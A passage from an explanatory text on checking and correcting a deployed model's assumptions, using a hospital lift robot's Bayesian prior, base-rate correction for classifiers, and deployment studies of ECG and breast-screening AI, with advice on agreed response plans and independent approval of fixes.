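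The guarantee holds because M does not tend to rise when the robot's probabilities are right. On the first trip, a robot with a Beta(10,190) prior gives an outage a probability of 5 per cent, and a uniform fallback gives it 50 per cent. An outage therefore multiplies M by 10, and a working lift multiplies it by about 0.53. The average of these factors, weighted by the robot's probabilities, is exactly 1. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and stays at 1 on average can exceed 1,000 in at most one run in 1,000.

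The table gives M for a uniform fallback.

| Outages and trips so far | Robot with Beta(10,190) | Robot with Beta(1,19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 6 in 20 | 70 | 7 |
| 12 in 40 | 3,100 | 12 |
| 18 in 60 | 63,000 | 16 |

With 50 quantities and a limit of 1,000 for each, the first robot sets off the alarm between its twentieth and fortieth trips. The second will almost certainly never set it off, because M levels off at about 32 if outages continue at 30 per cent. By then the robot has learned the true rate from its own trips, and its prior is doing little further harm. (A robust mixture makes a similar comparison internally and shifts its weight without waiting for an alarm.)

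This monitor is poor at detecting late changes. After 1,000 trips at a steady rate, the robot and the fallback have learned almost the same thing, so if the lift then deteriorates, both will react equally slowly and M will hardly change. The designer can fix this by restarting the comparison each week with a fresh uniform fallback. If the chance of a false alarm is limited to 0.001 a week for each quantity, the chance of any false alarm among 50 quantities is at most 5 per cent a week.

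Choi's guarantee holds even if the agent chooses its own inputs, so the robot can decide when to use the lift. But the monitor gets no data on the lift while the robot avoids it. An alarm also doesn't show whether the prior was wrong, the lift has changed, or outages happened to cluster. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns of a similar difficulty in systems that adapt as they work, where a monitor's scores can depend on one another although the test assumes that their order doesn't matter.

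Separate monitors can narrow down the cause. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes one for credit models that takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only whether the model's scores still separate the loans that default from those that don't, so a general rise in defaults doesn't set it off. A manufacturer with robots in many hospitals could use a similar monitor to distinguish a year in which every lift got worse from a prior that fails to separate good lifts from bad ones.

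Monitors can also be too slow to prevent harm. In a test of systems that answer only when they are confident enough, *Available Guardrails* (2026) changed the correct outcomes for 2.5 per cent of cases without changing the mix of inputs. Monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3 per cent of the time.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Sometimes the designer knows what has changed. Suppose the robot has a classifier that listens to the lift's motor and estimates the probability that it is about to fail. Its developers trained it on recordings of which half came from failing lifts, so that it would hear enough examples. In the hospital, only 1 per cent of recordings come from failing lifts. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, the robot needs to correct it:

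corrected odds = classifier's odds × (new base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1 and the new odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The corrected probability is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

Saerens and colleagues showed in 2002 how to make this correction when the new base rate is unknown, without finding out which lifts actually failed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the method. One starts with the training base rate, corrects every estimate, and takes the average of the corrected estimates as the new base rate, then repeats the process until the rate settles.

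The correction assumes that only the proportions of failing and healthy lifts have changed. Lifts of each kind must still sound as they did in training. If building work makes healthy lifts so noisy that they score 0.9 as often as failing ones, that score carries no information and the right answer is 1 per cent, but the formula still gives 8 per cent. The repeated version can do worse, because the many high scores may increase its estimate of how common failures are, which raises the estimate for every lift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the method needs a classifier that is already well calibrated and reasonably accurate.

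Correcting base rates cannot supply information that the classifier lacks. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested a classifier of mass-shooting risk on records from a new source and corrected it with that source's true base rates, but it still identified none of the cases in the highest risk category. A probability of zero also stays at zero after correction, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes, just like the probability of an omitted hypothesis.

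Where the assumption holds well enough, the benefit can be large. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested a public model that estimates the probability of heart conditions from electrocardiograms. In records from 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital, the model's average probability for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40 per cent, but 5.1 per cent of patients had it. The model's outputs behaved as if about half of patients had each condition. Correcting them with the frequencies in the training data brought the average for aortic stenosis to within about half a percentage point of the actual rate.

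The correction left the model's ranking of patients unchanged. For pericardial effusion, which affected only 0.6 per cent of the patients, the corrected estimates were still worse than giving every patient the same average probability. A correction fitted to outcomes from the Boston hospital did slightly better than using that average.

### A breast-screening system in use

Otabor and colleagues used past records. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of Google's mammography system alongside normal care at 12 London screening sites. The system read 9,266 women's scans in the winter of 2023–24, but its results did not affect their treatment.

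The system gives each scan a score and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds using data mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. They had aimed to keep the system's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, but at the second service it was still more than five points above.

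Like a Bayesian prior, the threshold depended on an expectation that new scans would resemble old ones. The system still ranked scans about as well as before, so changing the threshold was a reasonable first response. Kelly and colleagues attribute the mismatch to newer scanners, changes in how human readers worked, and differences in the women screened. They expect that a larger change in the images could require retraining.

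The two-week review relied on recall rates because cancer outcomes weren't available yet. By its end, the study had only 73 cancers found by screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a test of whether the system serves a group of women as well as human readers do needs 150 to 200 such cancers in that group. Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week, which made drift hard to distinguish from chance. A hospital robot has an easier task with the lift because it learns the outcome of every trip within minutes.

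### Responding to a failed check

If the assumptions about the data hold up but the prior's mean or strength looks wrong, the designer can widen the prior. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) describes replacing the prior with a weaker one that avoids the conflict. Evans and Moshonov caution that changing a prior simply to remove a conflict is hard to justify scientifically, and prefer collecting more data where possible. A designer can largely answer this objection by preparing replacements in advance. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes how an analyst can specify a hierarchy of priors before seeing the data, then move up it until the conflict disappears. For the lift, the hierarchy might run from Beta(10,190) to Beta(1,19) to the uniform prior.

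If outages come in runs or always fall on Tuesday mornings, widening the prior won't help, and the designer needs to add hypotheses that allow those patterns. If a learned model can no longer distinguish good lifts from bad ones, its developers have to retrain it in practice environments that include whatever has changed.

These repairs take time, so the hospital also needs a measure it can put in place the same afternoon. It could limit the robot to carrying linen, or have a porter approve each lift trip the robot makes with medicine. The hospital should withdraw the robot if nobody knows how far the error extends and a mistake could seriously harm a patient before anyone noticed.

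The designer shouldn't make these decisions alone, because the checks assess her own work. Before release, she and the hospital can agree on the thresholds, the response to each kind of failure, and who may order that response. Kelly and colleagues similarly call for change-control plans drawn up in advance and for independent monitoring. Any nurse in charge of a ward should be able to restrict the robot, since a needless restriction only delays a few deliveries. Lifting a restriction should require approval from someone who didn't design the prior. The robot is a poor judge of its own prior because it would use that prior to weigh the evidence against it.

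### Checking a revision with new data

Suppose the designer sees 6 outages in 20 trips, installs a prior centred on 30 per cent, and tests it on the same 20 trips. The prior will pass easily, even if one long breakdown caused all six outages. Trying several revisions makes it more likely that a bad prior will pass. If each of ten bad revisions independently has a one in five chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 89 per cent.

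Double counting can also change what the robot does. Suppose the designer installs the posterior after those 20 trips, Beta(7,33), as the new prior. If the robot then updates on the same log, its estimate rises from 17.5 to 21.7 per cent, which is enough to send it to the ramp.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) avoids such reuse by dividing patients with known outcomes into three groups, one to correct the base rate, one to set decision thresholds, and one to audit the result. For the lift, the designer could revise the prior with one week's trips and test it on the next week's. If it fails again, she can use the second week's trips to make another revision, but she will need a third week's trips to test that one.
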